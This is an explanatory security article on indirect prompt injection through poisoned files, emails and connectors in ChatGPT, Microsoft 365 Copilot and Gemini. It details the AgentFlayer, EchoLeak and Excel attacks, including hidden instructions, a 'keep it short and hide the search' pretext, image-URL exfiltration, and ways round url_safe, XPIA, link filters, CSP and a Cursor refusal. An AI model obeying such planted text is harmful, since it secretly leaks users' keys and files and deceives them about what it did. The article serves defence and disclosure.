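# Poisoned shared files and cloud-drive connectors in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

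## What can a connected assistant read, and how can a file give it orders?

ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini are AI assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text they receive. Such a model cannot use a user's own documents until they are supplied to it. A connector supplies them by letting the assistant search and read the user's account in another service, such as Google Drive or Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive. The user can then ask about last year's contracts without first finding and uploading them.

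The same drives hold documents that other people wrote. A poisoned file is a document containing instructions meant for an assistant. The assistant may follow them, search the user's other files for something valuable and send it to the attacker. Security researchers demonstrated versions of this attack against all three products in 2025.

### Whose files the assistant can reach

In June 2025, OpenAI let business users connect ChatGPT to their cloud storage. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Integrates with Dropbox, Google Drive for Business* (2025), the launch covered Google Drive, Dropbox, OneDrive, Box and SharePoint, and OpenAI said ChatGPT would respect each organization's existing access controls. OpenAI originally called these links connectors and now calls them apps. Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?*, a vendor's blog post, attributes the change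 to the fact that some of them now carry out actions as well as retrieve data. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, users install an app through a plugin, which can contain several apps.

To connect a drive, the user signs in to their Google or Microsoft account and approves a list of permissions on that provider's screen. The user may have little choice about which permissions to approve. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* directs users who get an error about missing permissions for Google apps to go back and select everything. The app can then reach whatever the account can. For instance, OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* explains that the SharePoint app searches SharePoint and work or school OneDrive content that the user's Microsoft account can already open. The user doesn't always have to name a source, either. Neowin's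 *ChatGPT now integrates with Google Apps, Microsoft Teams, Dropbox, and more* reported that ChatGPT could draw on a connected Gmail account, calendar and contact list automatically. ChatGPT's permission settings, which range from asking every time to allowing all actions, control when it asks for approval but don't change what the app can reach.

Microsoft 365 Copilot needs no separate connection to SharePoint and OneDrive because it runs inside the same subscription as the files. It fetches files through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read an organization's Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft limits Copilot to the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open. A switch named Work IQ controls whether Copilot can refer to any work data, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*.

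Gemini uses an engine that Google calls Workspace Intelligence to search Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat for material relevant to a request. Gemini, too, retrieves only files that the user has the right to see. Administrators can turn off search for any of these sources, but Gemini will still read a document that the user has open or links to in the request.

All three vendors promise that the assistant will read only files the user has permission to open. This addresses the risk that an employee could get payroll records by asking the assistant for them. But the rule applies regardless of who wrote a file, so a stranger can make a file readable to the assistant by sharing it with the user.

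### From question to answer

In a harmless example from OpenAI's help page, a user with Google Drive connected asks ChatGPT to find a project brief and summarize the next steps. Roughly the following happens.

1. Depending on the settings, ChatGPT asks for approval to read from the drive.
2. The assistant derives a search query from the request, and the connector runs that query with the user's permissions.
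3. The search returns the passages that match best, perhaps from the brief itself and perhaps from a colleague's meeting notes on the same project.
4. The application joins these passages to the user's request and to the system instructions, the standing directions that the vendor writes for the model. The result is the context: all the text the model has before it when it answers.
5. The model writes an answer, and the chat page displays it, turning simple typed marks into headings, tables, links and pictures.

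Steps 2 to 4 are retrieval. Microsoft calls this way of connecting an answer to real information "grounding". *The life of a prompt*, by two Google product managers (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024), describes much the same sequence for a request to summarize third-quarter sales, where Gemini might draw on emails, earlier presentations and related documents. It gives the size of Gemini's context as two million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or about 3,000 pages. The user normally sees only the question and the answer with its citations.

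The vendors' diagrams are simplified, but outside evidence supports the key point that search results enter the prompt as text. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, extracted Copilot's system instructions and reproduced them in his Black Hat slides, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024). The instructions describe a search tool that returns its results to the model as a string of text.

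### Indirect prompt injection

Harmless passages in the model's context only inform its answer. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a passage contains orders instead, an attack they named indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the user typed the hostile prompt. In this attack, the instructions are in content the model reads, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's chat.

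The group built test assistants on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and gave them mock tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, and storing notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, by placing instructions in parts of a web page hidden from human readers. In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but gave it no script for doing so. The tester asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the tester's plans and work. After the tester gave a name, Bing Chat offered a link containing a code made from that name and assured the tester that the link led to an exclusive community.

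Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when they came from a web page. These worked examples don't show how often such attacks would succeed. The mock tools served prepared content, and when Greshake and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, their injections lost much of their effect inside larger applications. They had already identified the risk of poisoned files, listing assistants that retrieve personal files among the systems an attacker could reach this way.

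A model can act on a sentence in somebody else's document because it receives its instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that is instructed to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The designer meant the CV only as material to score, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction. A developer can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too, so they can make the model less likely to follow the hidden line but can't guarantee that it won't.

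Older technologies had the same weakness until engineers separated commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers now prevent it with parameterized queries, which fix in advance what counts as command and what as data.

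In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that he named the wider term prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix, which he doubts will ever exist for language models. Willison similarly holds that nobody knows how to prevent the attack with complete reliability.

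David C prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges for them. A connected assistant fits that description well because it reads the poisoned file and can open the victim's drive, which whoever wrote the file cannot do.

### How a picture can carry a secret

Once the assistant has found a secret, the attacker still needs a way to receive it. The ordinary behavior of web pages can provide one.

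A web page usually stores its pictures as web addresses. When the page loads, the browser requests each picture from the server at its address, without the user clicking anything. Pictures in a chat answer can work the same way. The model writes a reference containing a web address in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. The chat page converts the reference into an image, and the browser fetches whatever the address points to.

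A web address can include extra text after the server's name, which websites use for things like search terms or image sizes. The server receives this text with the request and often logs it. Suppose a poisoned file gets the model to write an image address on the attacker's server and add a password from another document in the drive. When the browser requests the image, it sends the password with the request, and the attacker reads it in the log. The image doesn't need to exist, and the victim may notice only a broken image or nothing at all.

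Exfiltration is moving data out of the victim's account to a place the attacker can read, and the route the data takes is the exit channel. Images are a convenient channel because the browser loads them automatically. An ordinary link can carry the same text, but the victim has to click it. Some software fetches links itself. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that Slack and Discord request any address pasted into a chat to show a preview, and that request delivers whatever the address contains. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its web searches, so private text may leave the drive during normal use, though this alone does not send it to an attacker.

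Google tells customers that their content is not shared unless a user in the organization explicitly shares it, and that Gemini checks for malicious content before it acts. A channel that sent data out automatically would defeat the first assurance without breaking any access rule, because the user would be allowed to read the file but would not have meant to share anything.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

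Willison's "lethal trifecta" puts these pieces together. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and some means of communicating with the outside. He adds that models do not behave identically every time, so a given attempt has a good chance of success and no certainty. The list is useful mainly because taking away any one item stops the theft, even if the model remains just as easy to mislead. (An attacker could still make it give the user a false summary.)

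Many assistants meet only some of the conditions on the list. An assistant that searches the public web without access to the user's accounts reads plenty of strangers' text but has little private data to leak, while one limited to notes the user wrote has private data but reads nothing from a hostile author. A connected drive supplies both private data and strangers' text, often through a single search, because contracts and credentials are stored alongside documents from customers, suppliers and job applicants. This happens without any misconfiguration, since shared drives are meant to hold other people's files together with the user's own.

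The remaining option is to block the channel that carries data out, and vendors have concentrated their repairs there. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking that channel.

Two cases from August 2024 came closest to the file attacks of the following year. At the Black Hat security conference, Bargury showed that an outsider's email could enter Copilot's search results and control its answer, for instance to give a user false bank details for a supplier. The same month, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how a message in a public channel could make Slack's assistant put an API key (a password one program uses to access another) from a private channel into a link. The user then had to click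 the link for the attack to work. Slack (2024) patched the flaw on August 20 and reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. Slack's assistant had begun to read uploaded files and Google Drive documents only on August 14, after PromptArmor had finished testing. PromptArmor thought a PDF with hidden instructions was highly likely to work just as well, but had not tried it.

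## How did one document make ChatGPT leak API keys from Google Drive?

At Black Hat in August 2025, Michael Bargury and his Zenity colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented a document that made ChatGPT search the victim's Google Drive for API keys and send them to the researchers. Their talk also included several other attacks, including ones that hijacked Cursor, an assistant for programmers, and a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Zenity Labs (2025) named all the attacks AgentFlayer in a press release, but journalists soon used the name for the ChatGPT attack alone.

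### What a thief can do with an API key

An API key is a password that one program uses to access another, and it shows which account the program is acting for. For example, a shop's website sends a key with each request to its payment company, which acts on the request because the key is valid. A key is in one respect easier to abuse than a person's password, because programs use it with no person present and the service usually can't ask for a second proof, such as a code from a phone. Anyone with a copy can use it from their own computer.

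The damage from a stolen key depends on the service. Someone who steals an OpenAI key can run OpenAI's models at the owner's expense, as the password-manager company 1Password explains. OpenAI warns that the owner may also lose data, or have their access interrupted once the thief has used up the quota. A stolen payment key can cost more. Stripe, a payment company, tells customers to deactivate a stolen key promptly because losses can continue until they do, and it doesn't promise to detect every theft. Owners are often slow to deactivate leaked keys. When GitGuardian (2026), a firm that searches for leaked credentials, retested a set of them that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

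API keys also suited the demonstration because a search for "API key" has a fair chance of finding the right document, and a key is short enough to fit in a web address.

### The hidden text

Suppose Nadia runs a small online shop and has connected her Google Drive to ChatGPT. A document in the drive named "Website setup" contains her payment service key, shop-demo-4471. Someone sends her a long supplier agreement, and she uploads it to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.

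The victim does the same in *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs' step-by-step account of the attack. An attacker can also put the file in the drive directly. According to Bargury's post about the talk, *Pwn the Enterprise*, the attacker only needs to know the victim's email address. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* explains that the attacker shares the file with that address, and the hidden instructions take effect when the victim asks ChatGPT to process it. Zenity calls this a "0click" attack, which is accurate only if the victim's request counts as normal use.

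Nadia's agreement looks ordinary, but it contains a passage she can't see. The researchers typed theirs in white letters one pixel high on a white page, and TechSpot reported that it was 300 words long. ChatGPT receives the characters whatever their color or size.

The passage began with fake labels, which imitated those that software puts around text extracted from a file and falsely marked the end of the page and the document. Another label introduced the rest as instructions for ChatGPT. Because a model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, a false ending can make the lines after it appear to come from outside the file. Real labels give little protection because anyone who can write in a document can type an imitation.

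The next part of the document was a story written in the user's voice. In it, the user claimed to have asked for a summary by mistake, and to be a developer who had to finish a feature by the end of the day and needed API keys stored somewhere in their drive. Zenity used the story because ChatGPT tends to resist instructions that involve sensitive information. A developer has a good reason to look for their own lost keys, and ChatGPT could not reliably detect that a stranger had written the request.

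Under the remaining instructions, ChatGPT had to search the drive, ignore the document itself, and write any keys it found into the address of an image. It had to keep the answer short, leave out the supposed mistake and the search, and end by saying it was glad to help. It also could not use code blocks, the boxes in which a chat page displays programming code. There, the image reference would have appeared as plain text and the browser would not have requested the image.

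Zenity didn't publish results for versions of the passage with parts removed, so its account doesn't show whether the false ending or the story had more effect on the model, or whether a blunter passage would have worked as well.

### From the drive to an image address

When Nadia asks for her summary, the context contains her request, the agreement and the hidden passage. ChatGPT follows the passage and searches her Google Drive for API keys, so the attacker doesn't need to know which file contains them. The connector runs the search with Nadia's permissions, so Google's access rules don't prevent it. The search returns the relevant lines of "Website setup", and shop-demo-4471 is now in the context alongside the attacker's instructions.

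ChatGPT then writes an answer that includes a reference to an image on a server the attacker controls. It adds a question mark and the key, shop-demo-4471, to the end of the image's address. If Nadia's browser requests the image, the key goes with the request. Zenity credits this method to Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had earlier used images to get data out of ChatGPT.

The researchers' first attempt failed at this point. ChatGPT displayed no image, and no keys reached their server.

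### The check that stopped the first attempt

OpenAI already had a safeguard against leaks of this kind. Rehberger had reported the problem to the company in April 2023. He noticed the safeguard that December and described it in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Before the chat page displayed an image, it sent the image's address to an OpenAI service named url_safe. If the service classified the address as unsafe, the page left the image out and the browser never contacted the image's server.

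The researchers' first image address was on a public service for testing software, and url_safe rejected it. According to Zenity, the model had already followed the hidden text, and the check prevented only the last step. In Nadia's case, shop-demo-4471 would appear in ChatGPT's answer but would not be sent anywhere else.

OpenAI didn't disclose how url_safe classified addresses. To test it, Rehberger made a separate image address on his own website for each letter and digit, 36 in all. The service accepted nine and rejected the rest, for no reason he could find. He used addresses like these to send out the word "hi" one letter at a time. This was slow and conspicuous, and he still considered the check a step in the right direction. He also found that ChatGPT's iPhone app lacked the check, because each version of the product had to call url_safe itself.

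Rehberger recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that Microsoft applied a content security policy (CSP) in May 2023 after he reported the same leak in Bing Chat. A CSP is a rule sent to the browser that limits the domains from which a page may load images and other content. Anyone can read a CSP and work out what it permits, whereas outsiders had to test url_safe by submitting addresses and seeing which ones passed.

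### Why a trusted storage domain let the key out

For their second attempt, the researchers moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, and changed the address in the hidden text to match. This time url_safe accepted the address and ChatGPT displayed the image. The storage service logged the browser's request, including the text after the question mark, and the researchers read the API keys in the log.

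The attacker's log now contains the name of a picture followed by Nadia's key, shop-demo-4471. The attacker can copy the key and use it to send requests to her payment service. Nadia sees a short, cheerful answer and a small picture instead of the summary she expected, and by then her browser has already sent the key. One of the videos from the talk used a transparent pixel, so a victim would not see even the picture.

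The weakness was judging an address by its domain, the part that names the site. The storage domain looks trustworthy because Microsoft owns it and runs the servers, but Microsoft rents space there to the public. Any customer can store a picture there and log every request for it. A domain check can confirm that Microsoft runs the server, but not whether the storage space belongs to a thief, who could then read the log.

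Rehberger found the same route and described it in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He listed three conditions for a leak: url_safe has to accept the site, an ordinary web request has to be able to carry data to it, and the attacker has to be able to see what the site received. Azure's storage domain met all three. He used it to extract a user's recent chat history, which ChatGPT placed in its system instructions, and showed that a malicious PDF could trigger the attack. The attack used no connector, so the faulty check had put ChatGPT users at risk even if they had not linked a drive.

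Rehberger reported this bypass and several others to OpenAI in October 2024, ten months before the Black Hat talk. Two months later, the security firm Tenable reported another bypass. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes a trusted domain whose links forwarded visitors to other websites, so an address could pass the check and still lead somewhere unsafe. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but Tenable was still asking for updates in March 2025 and published its advisory with the issue unresolved. OpenAI had therefore received at least two warnings that data could leave through a trusted domain before Zenity demonstrated the risk with a connected drive.

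### How much the attacker could take

The method worked better for small secrets than for large files. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that it could not transfer entire documents, and TechSpot likewise reported that each request could carry only a limited amount of data. This is probably at least partly because a web address can hold only so much added text.

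This limit on each request would have protected a long contract from being copied whole. It did not protect Nadia's key, which is only 14 characters long, and the hidden text allowed for several keys in one address. An attacker could also try to obtain more data with further images or files, though Zenity did not demonstrate this.

### What OpenAI changed

Little has been published about the repair. TechSpot wrote in August 2025 that the researchers had reported the vulnerability to OpenAI "earlier this year", and The Decoder wrote that OpenAI quickly patched it. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the status as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)" and records a bounty of $1,111, compared with $8,000 for the Copilot Studio finding. Customers had nothing to install because OpenAI made the fix on its own servers.

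Bargury's wording doesn't make clear what OpenAI fixed. OpenAI may have trained the model or a filter to recognize that particular hidden text, or it may have closed the route through the storage domain. The first fix would be weaker, because an attacker can easily reword the text. Bargury made this point about Microsoft's fix for Copilot Studio, according to SC Media's report on the talk, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). Microsoft had blocked the prompts that Sharbat used, but Bargury expected the same instructions to get through if they were worded differently.

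In the Zenity team's attack on Cursor, for example, researcher Marina Simakov asked it to find all the API keys in a collection of code, and it refused. She then asked it to find "apples", which she had defined as any text beginning with the characters typical of a common kind of access token, and it did.

Rehberger later wrote on Embrace The Red that OpenAI had also worked on the route by which data escaped, making further changes to url_safe around August 2025. He credited those changes with stopping both the Black Hat attacks and his own. His earlier post about chat histories fits that timing. He noted there that the check was no longer visible in the browser, which suggested that OpenAI was changing something, but he had asked the company about a fix several times over the previous month without getting an update.

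OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains the new rule. The company keeps an index of public web addresses, built by a program that explores the web without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the exact address is in the index. Otherwise, it either tries a different website or warns the user and lets them decide. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Trusted sites can forward visitors elsewhere, as in Tenable's report, and a list strict enough to be safe would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click past them.

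The new rule handles Nadia's case without anyone having to decide whether the storage domain is trustworthy. The attacker's picture might be public, and its plain address might be in OpenAI's index. But the address ending in shop-demo-4471 did not exist until ChatGPT wrote it, so the index should not contain it and ChatGPT should not load the picture automatically.

In a separate post on prompt injection, OpenAI says the check, now called Safe Url, detects when ChatGPT would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT may then show the user the information and ask for confirmation, which would give Nadia a chance to recognize her key. The rule is stronger than the one it replaced, though Rehberger points out that choosing among addresses already in the index can still reveal a little information. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that the security firm Radware disclosed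 in early January 2026, leaked data by choosing among fixed addresses prepared in advance. Radware's ShadowLeak, disclosed in September 2025, also sent data out through a requested address.

Even with a perfect check on addresses, ChatGPT could still read the hidden text, abandon the summary and search the drive. OpenAI says the safeguard covers only quiet leaks through an address and does not guarantee that content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

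In two of Zenity's other ChatGPT videos, the researchers planted a false entry in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. In one, the false memory made ChatGPT recommend a malicious software library when the victim asked for code. In the other, it made ChatGPT try to talk the victim into doing something foolish. Neither attack has to send a secret out through an image, so a check on image addresses would not necessarily stop it. *Pwn the Enterprise* gives a single "fixed" status for all three demonstrations and doesn't explain how OpenAI dealt with the memory attacks.

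### Google Drive and the other connectors

Zenity concluded that the attack would work against any service a user could connect to ChatGPT, including GitHub, SharePoint and OneDrive, but its published demonstration covers only Google Drive. Some coverage did not make this distinction. For instance, Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* lists SharePoint alongside Google Drive as a source the attack could steal from.

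It is reasonable to infer that the attack could also work through ChatGPT's other connectors. The hidden text arrived in an uploaded file and the keys left through an image in the chat page, so neither step depended on where the keys were stored. Only the search for the keys involved Google Drive, and the other connectors provide the same kind of search. According to TechSpot, Andy Wen, a senior director of security at Google Workspace, also told the press that the weakness was not specific to Google's platform. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the way the attack worked supports his claim.

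Still, differences between connectors could affect a theft. One service's search might return the line containing a key, while another's might return only a file's title or the wrong passage. An organization might also restrict what its SharePoint connection could reach. Without a test on each service, nobody knows how reliably the attack would have worked there, and Zenity doesn't say how often it succeeded on Google Drive. The demonstration proves that the theft was possible with the defenses OpenAI had at the time. The researchers' choice of Google Drive isn't evidence that it was weaker than the other services.

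Two months earlier, on June 11, the research group Aim Labs had disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told Hackread that AgentFlayer used a subset of EchoLeak's techniques.

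## How could outside content make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's files?

EchoLeak was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, discovered it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim Labs demonstrated the attack with an email, not a shared file, but the data at risk included files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft gave EchoLeak the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

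*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's full account of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later analysis that relies only on public information and does not reproduce the attack. Separately, in 2025, the security researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in an Excel file and got Copilot to put the victim's emails into a link.

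### From the inbox to the answer

Only people signed in to the organization can use Copilot. But Copilot searches the user's mailbox along with their files and Teams chats, and any outsider who knows an employee's address can add text to that mailbox by sending an email.

Suppose Omar works in the accounts department of an engineering firm. On Monday he receives an email from a stranger that looks like a guide to office procedures, and he ignores it. On Thursday he asks Copilot how the firm sets up a new supplier. Copilot's search returns a page from the finance team's SharePoint site that includes the password for the firm's payment system. It also returns a passage from the stranger's email, which contains instructions to take the most sensitive item available and add it to the address of an image. Copilot includes an image in its answer with the password in the address, and Omar's browser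 sends the password when it requests the image.

Omar never opened the email or mentioned it to Copilot. Aim's email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot could retrieve it for many kinds of ordinary questions. In the ChatGPT attack, Nadia had to upload the poisoned agreement and ask for a summary.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack of its kind because of this difference. In earlier attacks, he writes, the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content, or the attacker could take only very restricted data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* made a broader claim, citing the researchers, that this was the first zero-click AI vulnerability ever discovered. The theft did need some user interaction, because Copilot reads the email only while answering a question, although SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that it needed none. Reddy and Gujral are more exact and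 assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally during normal work.

Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. Aim had to get past a filter on incoming text, a filter on links, the need for the victim to click, and a browser rule about images.

### A filter that looked for orders to an AI

Copilot's first defense was the XPIA classifier, a program meant to detect hostile instructions and stop them before they reached the model. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged a crude email that addressed Copilot by name and asked it to ignore its previous instructions and send data to a web address.

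Aim's email addressed the employee instead. It never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI, and its instructions read like a request from one person to another. Ravia reports that this wording got the email past the classifier.

Ordinary business emails often contain instructions, such as to send figures, quote a reference number or keep a message confidential. A filter can't easily spot an attack that uses the same words as a legitimate request to a human reader. Ravia adds that developers have too few good examples of real attacks to train a classifier on, while attackers can vary the topic, wording, tone and language. He considers detection difficult but not impossible. He doesn't say how many versions Aim tried, so we can't estimate from his account how much hostile email the classifier caught. The classifier also may not cover every use of Copilot, according to Microsoft's description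 as reported in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026).

Aim used the same approach to hide the attack's source. Copilot normally cites the emails and files behind an answer, which could have led Omar to the stranger's message. Aim therefore told the email's "recipient" never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the citations. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the victim would notice only what looked like a broken link or image.

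### Links in a form the filter didn't recognize

Aim first planned to get the data out through a link to the attacker's server, which the employee would have to click.

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* described an earlier attack, from 2024, that used a link to leak data. The attack began with a malicious email or shared document. Copilot read the victim's other emails or documents without asking for approval, then hid what it had found in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. By the time Aim tested it, Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers before the user could click them, but kept links to safe destinations such as the company's internal pages.

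Copilot's filter removed links in the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes immediately after the words that the user sees. But it missed links in Markdown's reference style, which works much like a footnote. The words come with a short label, and a separate line gives the address for that label. The two forms look the same on the finished page. Ravia lists several variations of the reference style that got through.

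This was an ordinary programming error, unrelated to how language models work. The filter and the chat page parsed the same text by different rules, so the page could create a link that the filter had not detected. If Microsoft had checked the links after the page created them, the notation would not have mattered.

Aim's attack now worked, but only if the employee clicked the link. That gave the company some protection, because a cautious employee might wonder why an answer about suppliers linked to an unknown website, and a busy one might ignore the link.

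Aim removed the need for a click by having Copilot write an image instead of a link, since browsers request images automatically. Markdown uses almost the same notation for images and links, and Copilot applied the same incomplete filter to both, so the reference style got the image through as well. Two of Microsoft's four barriers therefore depended on that one filter.

### A trusted service that fetched the attacker's address

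The image still didn't load. Copilot's content security policy didn't list the attacker's server as an allowed source of images, so the browser blocked the request.

Aim could read the list, which had about thirty entries. Nearly all were Microsoft services, and some covered every address within a domain, including all of SharePoint's. Microsoft rents SharePoint sites to the public, so an attacker could rent one, just as Zenity's researchers had rented Azure storage to get past ChatGPT's check.

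However, a rented SharePoint site was less useful to a thief than rented storage. SharePoint no longer lets customers run their own programs on its servers, and Aim found no direct way to collect the text at the end of an image address. Aim therefore needed a service on the list that would forward the request to another server.

Ravia describes finding a way around the content security policy through SharePoint, which can display material from other websites inside its pages. The browser contacts SharePoint, which the policy allows, and SharePoint's server then fetches the material from the outside address given in the request. The policy controls only what the browser does, so it doesn't affect a request made by Microsoft's own server. But this route required the employee to be connected to SharePoint and to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

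Aim then found a Microsoft Teams service that also fetched outside addresses but required no invitation. Teams was on the list too, so the employee only had to ask Copilot a question for the attack to work.

Omar's browser requests an image from the Teams service. The service then requests the attacker's address, which contains the password, and the attacker finds the password in their server's log. If Omar's employer monitors its network, it sees his computer connecting to Teams, which probably happens hundreds of times a day.

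There were legitimate reasons for the two Microsoft services to fetch outside content and for the policy to allow them, but the combination created a weakness. To keep data inside the company, Microsoft needed to know which servers the browser could contact and which of those would contact other servers on request.

### What data was within reach

Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context. That context included the user's conversation with Copilot, details such as the names of the user and organization, and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams chats.

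A file could therefore leak only if Omar had permission to open it and Copilot had placed part of it in the context. In Zenity's attack, the hidden text made ChatGPT search the victim's drive for API keys. Aim's instructions, as Ravia describes them, made Copilot choose the most sensitive item already in the context, so what the attacker received depended partly on what the victim asked. If Omar asked about office opening hours, the attacker might get nothing of value, while a manager asking about a planned merger could expose much more.

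Reddy and Gujral also write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Copilot does search such files while answering, but Ravia doesn't describe the email triggering a separate search. Logue later showed that hidden text could make Copilot run one, although it searched for emails.

### LLM scope violation

Aim called the central step of the attack a large language model (LLM) scope violation. Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

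His definition relies on the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Omar is allowed to read both the stranger's email and the finance page, so Copilot breaks no access rule by retrieving them together. Copilot becomes the confused deputy, in David C's terms, when it follows the email's request to pick out the password. This violates least privilege because a stranger's email does not need the firm's passwords, and its author could not have opened the page.

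Ravia argues that the term "prompt injection" is too broad to guide engineers in designing defenses. He compares it with "buffer overflow", a family of errors in which a program writes more data into a part of memory than fits there. Once engineers had identified the stack overflow as a specific kind, they could design a defense called a stack canary, a known value that the program places in memory next to the data at risk. The program stops if that value changes. Ravia hopes for a similar defense for language models that detects when outside text is directing the model to internal data, however the attacker words it.

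He had a commercial interest in the idea. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, promotes the company's guardrails against scope violations but includes no test results. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in EchoLeak, describing it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products and another example of his lethal trifecta.

The term identifies when harm begins, but it is hard to turn into a defense because employees often need Copilot to combine outside and inside material. Omar might ask whether a supplier's emailed invoice matches the contract in SharePoint. To answer, Copilot has to use the supplier's text to decide what to look for in a private file. A guardrail would need to let Copilot use facts from the email without following instructions in it, and the XPIA classifier had already failed to make that distinction.

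Reddy and Gujral propose a simpler rule, under which Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user asked for it. Omar could still ask Copilot to check his invoice, but Copilot wouldn't use the stranger's guide to answer his question about suppliers. They acknowledge that Copilot might ignore relevant information if outside content is kept separate.

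### From the January report to the June disclosure

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began partial repairs in April 2025 and completed a server-side fix in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on June 11, the same day Aim published its research. SiliconANGLE reported that Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had dealt with the problem. The May date is the least certain, because Ravia gives no date for the fix and Willison wrote only that it had been rolled out by June 11. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

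Aim's statements conflict on whether a company could have protected itself before then. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Security blames Copilot's default configuration and says organizations can set Copilot to ignore outside emails. Such a setting would have kept the stranger's email out of Omar's answer. Microsoft may have added the setting as part of the repair, which would make both statements true. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications.

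They also write that Copilot now removes reference-style links and embedded images from outside content. This would close the gap in the link filter before the model reads the text. They don't mention any change to the Teams service that fetched the attacker's address. A year later, Taler (2026) reported in *SearchLeak* that it was still possible to get data out of Copilot by other means.

### A spreadsheet with a false login button

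Logue's attack began with an Excel file whose first sheet held invented but believable content, such as financial figures, according to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025). If Omar receives this file and asks Copilot to summarize it, the attack proceeds as follows.

1. White text on the first sheet directs Copilot to read the second sheet before it writes the summary.
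2. More white text on the second sheet changes the task little by little, until Copilot is no longer summarizing anything.
3. Copilot uses its email search tool to fetch Omar's recent work emails and makes a list of their contents.
4. It converts the list into hexadecimal code, which represents each character as a pair of digits or letters. "Hi", for example, becomes 4869.
5. It tells Omar that the document contains sensitive information and that he must log in to see it. Below this, it displays what looks like a login button with a picture of a lock.
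6. Omar clicks the button. Its link contains the coded emails, so the click sends them to the attacker's server, where the attacker can easily decode them.

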